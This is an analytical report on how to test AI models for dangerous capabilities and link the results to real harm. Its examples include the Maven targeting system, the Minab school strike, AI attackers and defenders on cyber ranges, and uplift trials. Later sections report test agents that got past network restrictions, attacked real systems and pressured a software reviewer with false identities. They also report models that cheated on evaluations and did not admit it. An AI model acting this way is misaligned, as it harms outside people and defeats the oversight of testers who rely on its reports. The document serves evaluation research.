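A persuasion operation's reach could matter more than its skill. In a rough calculation, an operation that talks to 1% of a country's adults and moves each of them by 13 points shifts the national average by 0.13 points. An operation that is only a third as persuasive but reaches 30% of adults shifts it by 1.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

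Repeated conversations could make the AI's effect last longer. If the effect faded at a constant rate over ten months, people kept about 83% of it from one month to the next. A monthly conversation that only restored the original effect would then keep the shift above 10 points indefinitely. However, opinions may fade fastest in the first few weeks, and people may tire of the subject or block the account. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

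The cited field evidence is more about how AI is used than about its effects. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold conversations with the public, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts. This evidence doesn't show how many people changed their minds, or whether coordinated accounts achieve more than the same number working separately. The experiments supply a plausible mechanism for harm at scale, but they don't measure such harm.

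Operators also face practical obstacles. Platforms can demand proof of identity, and these conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people outside a paid study will spend discussing policy with a stranger. An operator who can't overcome those obstacles gains little from a more persuasive model.

### The Maven system and the strikes on Iran

Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the software puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can then choose one, compare the available weapons and order a strike without leaving the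 program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

In a series of US Army exercises, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Much of that gain came from joining existing sources and tools, but better models also helped. An unnamed official credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

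The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as CSIS says they could have struck without it. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each review could take longer because many people could prepare strikes in parallel and in advance. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

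#### The Minab school

One of the first day's strikes hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

US databases still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. By 2017 a wall separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

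*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting, which included interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials said that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff had expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The officials listed overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated images. They also said that the pace of the attack left less time for further checks.

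#### Competing accounts

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. After the strike, however, the company added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. They are evidence that software could perform such a check, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

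Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people who worked from outdated information. In a third account, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software had alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff disregarded the alerts for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

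This last account is hard to reconcile with the first. If staff ignored explicit warnings, they can't simply have trusted the software too much. The two accounts may describe different people or programs. In both accounts, the underlying record was wrong and haste discouraged anyone from checking it.

The military had also cut the staff who might have done so. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. Mistakes of this kind also happened before AI. In 1988, a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel.

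The Pentagon has not released its findings, which could settle some of these questions. In *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July that members of Congress were pressing for their release. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, and O'Connor found it still unpublished on 26 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by failing to verify the target. That finding concerns the military's duty to check and doesn't depend on what the AI did.

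#### Why a test of the model would not address the failure

If critics are right that reliance on AI contributed to the strike, a test of Maven's peak skill might still have missed the risk, because it would probably measure how well Maven recognises objects. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. But a system that identified every building perfectly could still have recommended this one as a target, because the database listed it as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard.

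A more capable model might have noticed the playground, but only if someone had given it recent images and asked it to compare them with the record. That task isn't hard, since a person with a web browser could have found the school.

A test of the language model would have been even less informative. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Testing Claude on the hardest problems it can solve would not measure how old a record is, how many people review it or how long they have to review it.

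An invented error rate can illustrate the effect of pace. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are based on outdated records that make civilian sites look military.

| Process | Targets per day | Outdated records | Share that review catches | Civilian sites struck per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, careful review | 100 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Fast, hurried review | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Fast, with a good automated check | 1,000 | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |

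The second process produces 50 times as many mistakes as the first, although the model is equally skilled in both. Higher volume accounts for a factor of ten and weaker review for a factor of five.

The third, automated process makes half as many mistakes per target as the first but five times as many per day. Whether it saves lives depends on how commanders use the extra speed. If they have a fixed list of 1,000 targets, the first process leads to an average of one mistaken strike and the third to 0.5. If they use the speed to attack ten times as many places, more civilians die. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible.

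### When integration adds to harm and when it limits it

Integration increases harm most when it removes the step that was limiting the harm. For the beginners in Active Site's trial, that step was physical work, and their AI models weren't connected to anything that could do it. For someone running an influence operation, the limiting step may be getting people to listen. In both cases, a model can outperform experts on a test while the person using it still can't get past that step.

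Military targeting was limited largely by staff time, and the same staff did the checking. Drew Cukor, who led the project that produced Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An analyst with 100 hours therefore had three for judgement. If software halves the gathering time, the analyst has more than 50 hours to examine the same targets, which would make mistakes less likely. But if commanders instead ask for many more targets, each may get no more attention than before, or less.

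Integration can also give planners information that would stop an attack. The 2019 note about the school never reached the people who planned the strike because two databases were not connected. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more integration for this reason, including automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps. More connections would have helped in Minab if the warning had then reached someone with the time and authority to act on it.

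This remedy works only when the people using the system want to avoid the harm. A military that doesn't want to hit a school has a reason to connect its targeting software to sources that could reveal one. A person trying to make a biological weapon or deceive voters has no such reason, so the checks have to come from outsiders, such as the company that runs the model or the platform that hosts the accounts used to deceive them.

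A model's mistakes also have opposite effects in the two situations. A wrong answer may ruin weeks of a beginner's work on something dangerous, which protects everyone else, but a wrong answer from a system that a military relies on to choose targets can kill people who were never meant to be targets. An evaluator who records only a model's best attempt will therefore tend to overstate the danger of helping beginners and understate the danger of military targeting.

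## Tests of whole operations, against the clock and against defenders

An evaluator judging how much harm a model could do needs to know how long an operation takes, what it costs, how much human help it needs and whether defenders can stop it. A peak-skill score doesn't measure any of these. Seven test designs could measure them, and researchers have already tried parts of several.

### Success as a curve over time and money

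An evaluator can run the same operation many times with a generous limit and record how much time and money each successful run used. Plotting the share of successes against spending gives a curve, and an ordinary benchmark score is a single point on it. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score understates what the model can do. METR (2026) says that a raw score is good enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

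On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, raising the budget per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the larger budget also made progress over the past year look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper.

Complete curves are expensive for long operations. AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. AISI's most expensive hacking runs cost almost $60 for up to 50 million tokens. At that price, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, so ten attempts at a week-long attack could cost more than $12,000. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

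Most published curves use tokens, but defenders care about hours, and the two Astra models took very different amounts of time on Zero Energy. A curve over time, however, depends on the speed of the computers running the model, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Without defenders in the test, the curve also can't show how many of the slower runs they would have stopped.

### Ranges with active defenders

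Testers can run the same attack with and without a defender who watches the network, blocks connections and changes passwords. They can report how often and how quickly the defender noticed the attack, how long the defender took to contain it, and how often the attacker reached the objective first.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran such a comparison with AI on both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 had one hour to attack each of two simulated networks and collect "flags", hidden strings that prove it gained access. The table shows the results when the same model defended the networks.

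| Defence | Flags taken on the 6-machine network | Flags taken on the 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| One AI defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The defender with full control cost less than $3 on either network. But on the larger one, it succeeded by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company would have lost its website and internal systems. David Chismon of the NCSC worries about this kind of self-inflicted damage. A useful test therefore also has to measure how much legitimate work the defender interrupts.

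Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic ranges built for professional exercises. On a simulated company network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over 6 in 12 hours. The defender still lost control of the network because it changed the users' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring software, where the attacker found a record of the new user passwords.

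A smaller model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker on that network after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But alias2-mini left the most important passwords unchanged and later locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker again took over 11 machines. A test that measured only detection time would have ranked alias2-mini above Opus 4.6, even though alias2-mini was the worse defender.

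The other professional range simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, before the attacker had taken over any machines. Without a defender, the attacker eventually took over 16 machines. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the defender, because the undefended attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended run lasted less than seven hours. A fairer comparison is with the undefended attacker's first two sessions. It controlled three machines after the first, which lasted about four hours, and eight in the second, which lasted about eleven.

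The defenders also had a 30-minute head start and full knowledge of the network. Each defended result comes from a single run, and the lead researchers' company, Alias Robotics, makes alias2-mini. The experiments are evidence that a defender can change the result, but weaker evidence of how much an average company would benefit.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) adds simulated users, whose normal activity the defender has to distinguish from the attack. Five people with experience reading computer logs also took the defender's role. Three faced one attack strategy and two faced another, so the groups are too small for a reliable comparison between people and AI.

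Testers can't infer how well a model will do against defenders from how well it does without them, because a model can become much better at breaking in without becoming better at evading detection. In Irregular's narrow tests, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but the two were almost equal at evading detection, scoring 52% and 51%.

### AI agents and professionals on a university network

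A simulated network usually lacks the old equipment and forgotten software of a real organisation. Lin, Jones and colleagues therefore used a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Ten professionals, with up to ten working hours each, and several AI systems looked for flaws in the network. The researchers scored every valid finding by severity and technical difficulty.

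They also tested their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents and a separate module checks their findings. A version that combined several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A version that used only GPT-5 beat five of them.

ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once by running up to eight agents in parallel. One professional, by contrast, noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it. But ARTEMIS struggled with software that requires a mouse and screen, and so missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. It also made more false reports, and with GPT-5, 5 of its 11 submissions were wrong.

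The study used a real network but not a realistic defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. Participants reported separate flaws instead of pursuing one objective through the network. The score rewarded technical difficulty, so the ranking partly measured peak skill. The models date from 2025 and are far behind the current best, so the study is more useful as a test design than as an estimate of today's risk.

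### Many targets and a fixed budget

To measure throughput, a tester could give an AI system a large set of different networks, a fixed sum of money and a fixed number of operator hours. The system would decide which networks to spend the money and hours on. The tester would report successes per pound and per operator hour.

Cost per success on a single task doesn't measure how well a system chooses its targets. Suppose 10 of 100 networks are easy and cost £5 each to break into, while the other 90 are too hard. A system that gives up on each hard network after spending £2 spends £230, or £23 per success. One that spends £50 on each before giving up spends £455 per success. Both systems have the same peak skill and break into the same ten networks, but the first spends about a twentieth as much.

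The university study comes close to this design, since it had thousands of machines and a time limit. Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with several models, and they estimate $60 for a professional. Combining these prices with the number of valid findings gives a rough cost per finding.

| Tester | Valid findings in ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
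|---|---|---|
| Average professional | 6.9 | $87 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | $66 |

The advantage disappears when findings are counted per hour of human work. A researcher watched the agents throughout for safety, so ARTEMIS with GPT-5 produced 0.6 valid findings per human hour, compared with 0.69 for a professional. A criminal who left the agents unattended would get far more valid findings per hour of their own work, but would still have to sort them from the false ones.

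A test needs many targets to detect a low success rate. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 targets for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The targets would also have to differ, because a system that failed on one copy of a network would probably fail on other copies for the same reason. The mix of easy and hard targets largely determines the result, so testers would need to base that mix on surveys of real organisations.

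### Beginners with free tools

Evaluators usually build or choose their scaffolds carefully. To find out what an unskilled criminal could do, they could recruit people without hacking experience and randomly give half of them a freely available scaffold and a cheap model. The other half would get a search engine and ordinary security tools. The main results would be the share of each group that completes an attack on a practice network and the time they take.

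Active Site's biology trial used the same basic method, and its wide margin of error shows why sample size matters. If 5% of beginners could complete an attack without AI and 15% with it, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 50%, about 15 people per group would be enough.

The choice of scaffold could decide the result of a trial with beginners. On the university network, Claude Code and another system refused the task, and a third stalled at an early stage, so all three found nothing. OpenAI's Codex outperformed only two of the ten professionals. Beginners limited to those tools might have looked harmless. But Lin and colleagues then published the code for ARTEMIS, which gave beginners a much stronger scaffold than any they could download before the study. Researchers would have to repeat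 the trial whenever a better free tool appeared.

Volunteers also differ from criminals, who may practise for months and buy help from one another, so a one-day trial would underestimate what criminals can do. Teaching many beginners to attack networks also creates some risk, which researchers could reduce by keeping all the work inside a closed range and choosing participants carefully.

### Counting human interventions

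Testers can record each time a person steps in, what the person does and how long it takes, instead of calling an operation "autonomous". Human time limits how many operations one person can run. If an attack succeeds with probability p and needs m minutes of human attention, the operator averages 60p/m successes per hour. With a 10% success rate and ten minutes per attempt, that is 0.6 successes an hour. Cutting the ten minutes to one raises it to six, the same gain as raising the success rate from 10% to 100%.

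In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a person started each session with one message and replied only "continue" when the agent occasionally paused for instructions. OpenAI likewise kept its experts from offering Astra ideas in the browser assessment. But people discovered that the first exploit had run against a version without some standard protections, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That discovery contributed far more to the result than a "continue" message would, though a simple count of human interventions would treat them the same.

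Testers can deal with this by sorting interventions into types, such as restarting the agent, approving a step or giving technical advice. They can also vary how detailed the advice is. Lin and colleagues asked ARTEMIS to look for four flaws it had missed, using five levels of hints. It found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it had the technical ability but often failed to recognise where to look. The results were erratic, with only one try at each level. ARTEMIS found one flaw with a detailed hint and with a vague one, but missed it with a hint in between.

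A count of interventions during the attack also omits the work done beforehand. An expert might spend a week preparing a scaffold that runs unattended for a month. That week matters a great deal if the scaffold is used only once, by the expert, but very little once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Researchers can run the same operation with every combination of several models and several scaffolds. Comparing runs that differ only in the model, or only in the scaffold, shows how much each contributes. The results also show whether the effect of one depends on the other, such as when a good scaffold helps only strong models.

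The university study includes part of such a comparison. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler scaffold called CyAgent, a difference of about one puzzle. The gap between the two scaffolds was much larger on the live network.

| Scaffold running GPT-5 | Total score on the network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 |
| Codex | 38.6 | 4 |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 4 |

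An evaluator who compared ARTEMIS and CyAgent only on puzzles would have concluded that the scaffold hardly mattered. On the network, the size of the scaffold's effect depends on the measure. ARTEMIS had only 50% more valid findings than CyAgent, but it scored almost three times as much because its findings were more serious and more difficult. Each system was run only once, so some of the difference may also be luck.

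Results also depended on the model. ARTEMIS scored 95.2 with the combination of models and 53.2 with GPT-5 alone. In another test, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran three models in the same scaffold on a practice network with 27 flags. Opus 4.6 captured 14, Opus 4.5 captured 8 and alias2-mini captured 1. Opus 4.6 also captured 14 when it used several agents instead of one.

The two studies can both be right, because Lin and colleagues compared entirely different scaffolds, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues changed only how one scaffold organised its agents. Faults also disrupted most of the Opus 4.5 runs, so the measured gap between the two Opus models may be larger than the real one. A full comparison would need repeated runs of every combination of model and scaffold. With three models, three scaffolds and 20 runs of each combination, that would be 180 runs for a single network.

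### A reporting sheet for an invented model

The table shows how a tester could report these measurements for a made-up model, M. In the main test, M runs in a free scaffold and attacks 1,000 different simulated small-business networks in two rounds, one without defenders and one with them. One operator spends 20 hours on each round.

| Measurement | Result for M |
|---|---|
| Hard exploit tasks solved | 1 of 50 |
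| Hardened networks taken over | 0 of 100 |
| Small-business networks taken over, no defenders | 60 of 1,000 |
| Taken over within 10 minutes, 1 hour and 8 hours | 10, 35 and 60 |
| Computing cost, no defenders | £6,000, or £100 per success |
| Successes per operator hour, no defenders | 3 |
| Human interventions, no defenders | 150 restarts, 50 approvals, no technical advice |
| Attacks detected when defenders were present | 900 of 1,000, after a median of 12 minutes |
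| Median time to containment | 40 minutes |
| Networks taken over before containment | 20 of 1,000, or 1 per operator hour |
| Legitimate logins the defenders blocked | 2% |
| Beginners who took over at least one network | 30 of 100 with M, 4 of 100 without |
| Stronger model in the same scaffold, no defenders | 60 becomes 90 |
| M in a basic scaffold, no defenders | 60 becomes 10 |

One operator could use M to take over 60 networks in 20 hours, even though M would look almost harmless if tested only on the exploit tasks. M is six times as successful with the free scaffold as with the basic one, while a stronger model would raise success by only 50%. Safeguards that block requests for difficult exploits would do little to stop these attacks. Detecting accounts that attack many networks would probably help more.

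In the sheet's results, defenders reduce M's successes by two-thirds. M never took over a hardened network in 100 attempts, but its true success rate against such networks could still be as high as 3.6%. To estimate harm from these results, a risk model would have to add how many people would use M this way and how much their victims would lose.

### When tests reached real systems

Realistic tests give a capable agent a difficult goal, hacking tools and often an internet connection. According to Martin, models from four companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) reached real systems during tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means.

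The break-in at Hugging Face in July was more sophisticated. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) summarises the companies' preliminary accounts. OpenAI was testing its models without the usual safeguards and let them connect only to an internal service for software packages. The models used a zero-day to get past that restriction while looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. They took thousands of actions and reached systems that Hugging Face used for its live service. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial AI models refused to analyse parts of the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from a criminal.

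Anthropic's three incidents had a simpler cause. The instructions described an outside company's test environment as an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models accessed the systems of real organisations.

#### AISI's 122 runs

AISI found a problem in its own tests on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

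In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes. The reviewer refused. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that human vigilance narrowly stopped some of the attempts.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also turned off the developers' safeguards and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

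The 19 actions were closely connected, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

#### Cheating and the extra checking it requires

Out-of-scope behaviour can also make test results wrong. A week before AISI discovered the incident, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked the testing software. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

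Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they didn't always admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore uses another AI to search the records of each run and has people review them before it publishes a result. It believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues caught a clear example in their own work. A team of agents collected 19 flags on the practice network but had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags.

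This checking adds work to every design above. A test with 1,000 targets produces 1,000 records, some of them many hours long. A shortcut that the system repeats on many targets could greatly inflate its success rate.

#### What testers changed

AISI used to give agents internet access by default in its cyber ranges, but now requires a specific reason for it. It is adding finer controls over what they can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules. In an update on these security changes on 1 October, AISI said that work remained. Siddik recommends that testers also list every password and outside connection an agent could use, try those routes themselves beforehand, and decide in advance who can stop the test and who will warn any victims.

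Clear instructions help too. Gooding describes a later AISI experiment in which GPT-6 Astra faced hard tasks in an entirely simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet use, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions prohibited internet use, it made such attacks in 2 of 500 runs. At that lower rate, a test with 122 runs would still have about a 39% chance of at least one attack, and a test with 1,000 runs would have attacks in about four runs on average. Testers therefore can't rely on instructions alone, especially in the large tests needed to measure throughput.

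Each way of making a test safer can also make it less realistic. Without internet access, an agent can't download the tools a criminal would use. On the university network, Lin and colleagues had someone watching who could stop the agents at any time, and no agent left the permitted area. But the IT staff were cooperating with the test, which removed the normal defences. A simulated internet avoids harm to outsiders, but Astra often recognised that its environment might be simulated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on a real network.

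## From test scores to estimates of harm

A test on 1,000 simulated networks can measure how many of them a model takes over, but not how many real companies criminals will harm with that model. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it stands for, in this case real-world harm. A university can check the predictive validity of its entrance exam by comparing students' exam scores with their later grades. To do the same for a dangerous capability evaluation, researchers would need pre-release scores for many models and a count of the harm people did with each one after release. The scores would also have to predict that harm better than a simple guess, such as assuming that next year's harm will be similar to this year's.

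No study seems to have done this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyber risk but acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any part of that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in real use. In one of its examples, language models that researchers had trained to sound warm had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models, but were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.

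### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI researchers have come closest to checking predictive validity, though they measured how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm follows. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave once released. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with that model.

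Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way for a model to game its training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions closely enough.

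Researchers could copy much of this design for cyber evaluations. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, measured forecasts and results the same way, and compared the forecasts with a naive guess. But they were counting bad replies, which were common enough to count in a sample of 1.3 million conversations. Serious attacks are far rarer, and the number of bad replies doesn't measure harm because a bad reply may harm nobody.

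### Why harm is harder to forecast

Suppose a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of use. Researchers would need to observe about 150 such models for a year each to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. A few years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence that a high score was a false alarm.

A developer can also respond to a high score in ways that prevent the predicted harm. OpenAI delayed Astra and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities because of the test results. If nobody ever uses Astra in a major attack, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may have been smaller than OpenAI thought. A simple comparison of models could even suggest that higher scores lead to less harm, since attackers in autumn 2026 mostly used cheap DeepSeek models while access to the highest-scoring models was restricted.

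The developers of open-weight models can't restrict their use in this way or monitor it. Anthropic could study 832 banned accounts because it runs Claude on its own computers. Investigators learned which models ARTEX users preferred mainly from control panels that attackers had left exposed. Researchers therefore have better records for models whose safeguards distort the outcome than for models without such safeguards.

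Victims often stay silent to protect their reputation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no public source with complete figures on how many large financial companies suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks each year. Estimates of total damage are also very uncertain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite a figure of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With a range that wide, a new model could add $50 billion in damage and no one could detect the change.

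The last obstacle is the pace of releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after OpenAI rated its predecessor Critical. Attackers who use a package like ARTEX can switch models, so there may never be a full year of incidents involving one model. Researchers can pool data from many models, but they have to assume that a given score meant the same danger throughout, even though prices, scaffolds and defences were changing.

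### Google DeepMind's map of attack costs

Most proposals for linking scores to harm try to fill in the steps between them. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, the work of a Google DeepMind team, start with what an attack costs. They describe three ways in which AI could increase the danger:

- **Capability uplift:** more people can launch sophisticated attacks.
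- **Throughput uplift:** attacks become faster and more numerous.
- **Novel risks from autonomous systems:** AI agents create new threats, for instance by doing their own reconnaissance and social engineering.

Rodriguez and colleagues studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. For each, they looked for the bottleneck stages and proposed measuring how much easier AI makes them. The measures include the time a task takes, the success rate, the expertise a person still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task on other targets. They compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods.

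To find the bottlenecks, they asked ten security experts at Google what resources it would take to repeat 13 major past attacks without AI. The experts estimated that, on average, 36% of the resources would go to "weaponization", which includes developing the malware or exploit, and 19% to reconnaissance. If AI reduced the resources needed for weaponization to zero, an attacker with fixed resources could carry out about 1.6 times as many typical attacks. If it did the same for reconnaissance, the attacker could carry out about 2.2 times as many.

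The tests Rodriguez and colleagues actually ran were more conventional. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 hacking challenges, with up to 30 commands for each, and solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at evading detection and similar tasks, but in only about 6% at exploiting flaws. The team concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them operate on a larger scale. These results provide little support for that conclusion, though it may be right, because success rates on challenges don't measure the time or money an attacker would save.

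### Whether attackers would use the ability

A cheaper attack causes no extra harm if attackers don't use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, therefore add two questions to the usual test of capability. The first is whether attackers would adopt the ability, which depends on its cost, its ease of use, and whether it helps them reach more victims or avoid detection. The second is how much damage would follow, which depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

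They tried this on chatbots used as hacking assistants. They wrote 100 realistic technical questions, phrased neutrally, as an attacker might, and put them to three leading models of 2024.

| Model | Questions it agreed to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the chatbots helped people learn known techniques faster but didn't let complete beginners carry out attacks or let criminals reach many more victims. Someone looking only at these scores might think the risk was higher.

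Phishing is their example of a capability that had less effect than researchers expected. Language models write convincing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another group recorded a sudden fall in March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them.

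A critic could answer that evaluators should test broadly and treat high scores as early warnings, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but argue that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to study. They also warn that the risk would rise considerably if someone released an open-source tool that automated the later stages of an attack. Criminals' use of ARTEX in 2026 fits that warning well, but the warning included no date or number, so it is hard to judge as a forecast.

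### Measuring uplift in people

Developers increasingly cite uplift trials in release decisions, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody could do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new danger. They also want each trial to include a test of the AI alone. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people contributed anything or just copied the model's answer.

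U depends heavily on how performance is measured. Suppose a criminal makes ten attempts a day without AI and a hundred with it, and one in ten succeeds either way. U is 1 if performance means successes per attempt, which makes the model look harmless, but 10 if it means successes per day. Because U is a ratio, it also doesn't show how common success is. It is 5 whether the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%.

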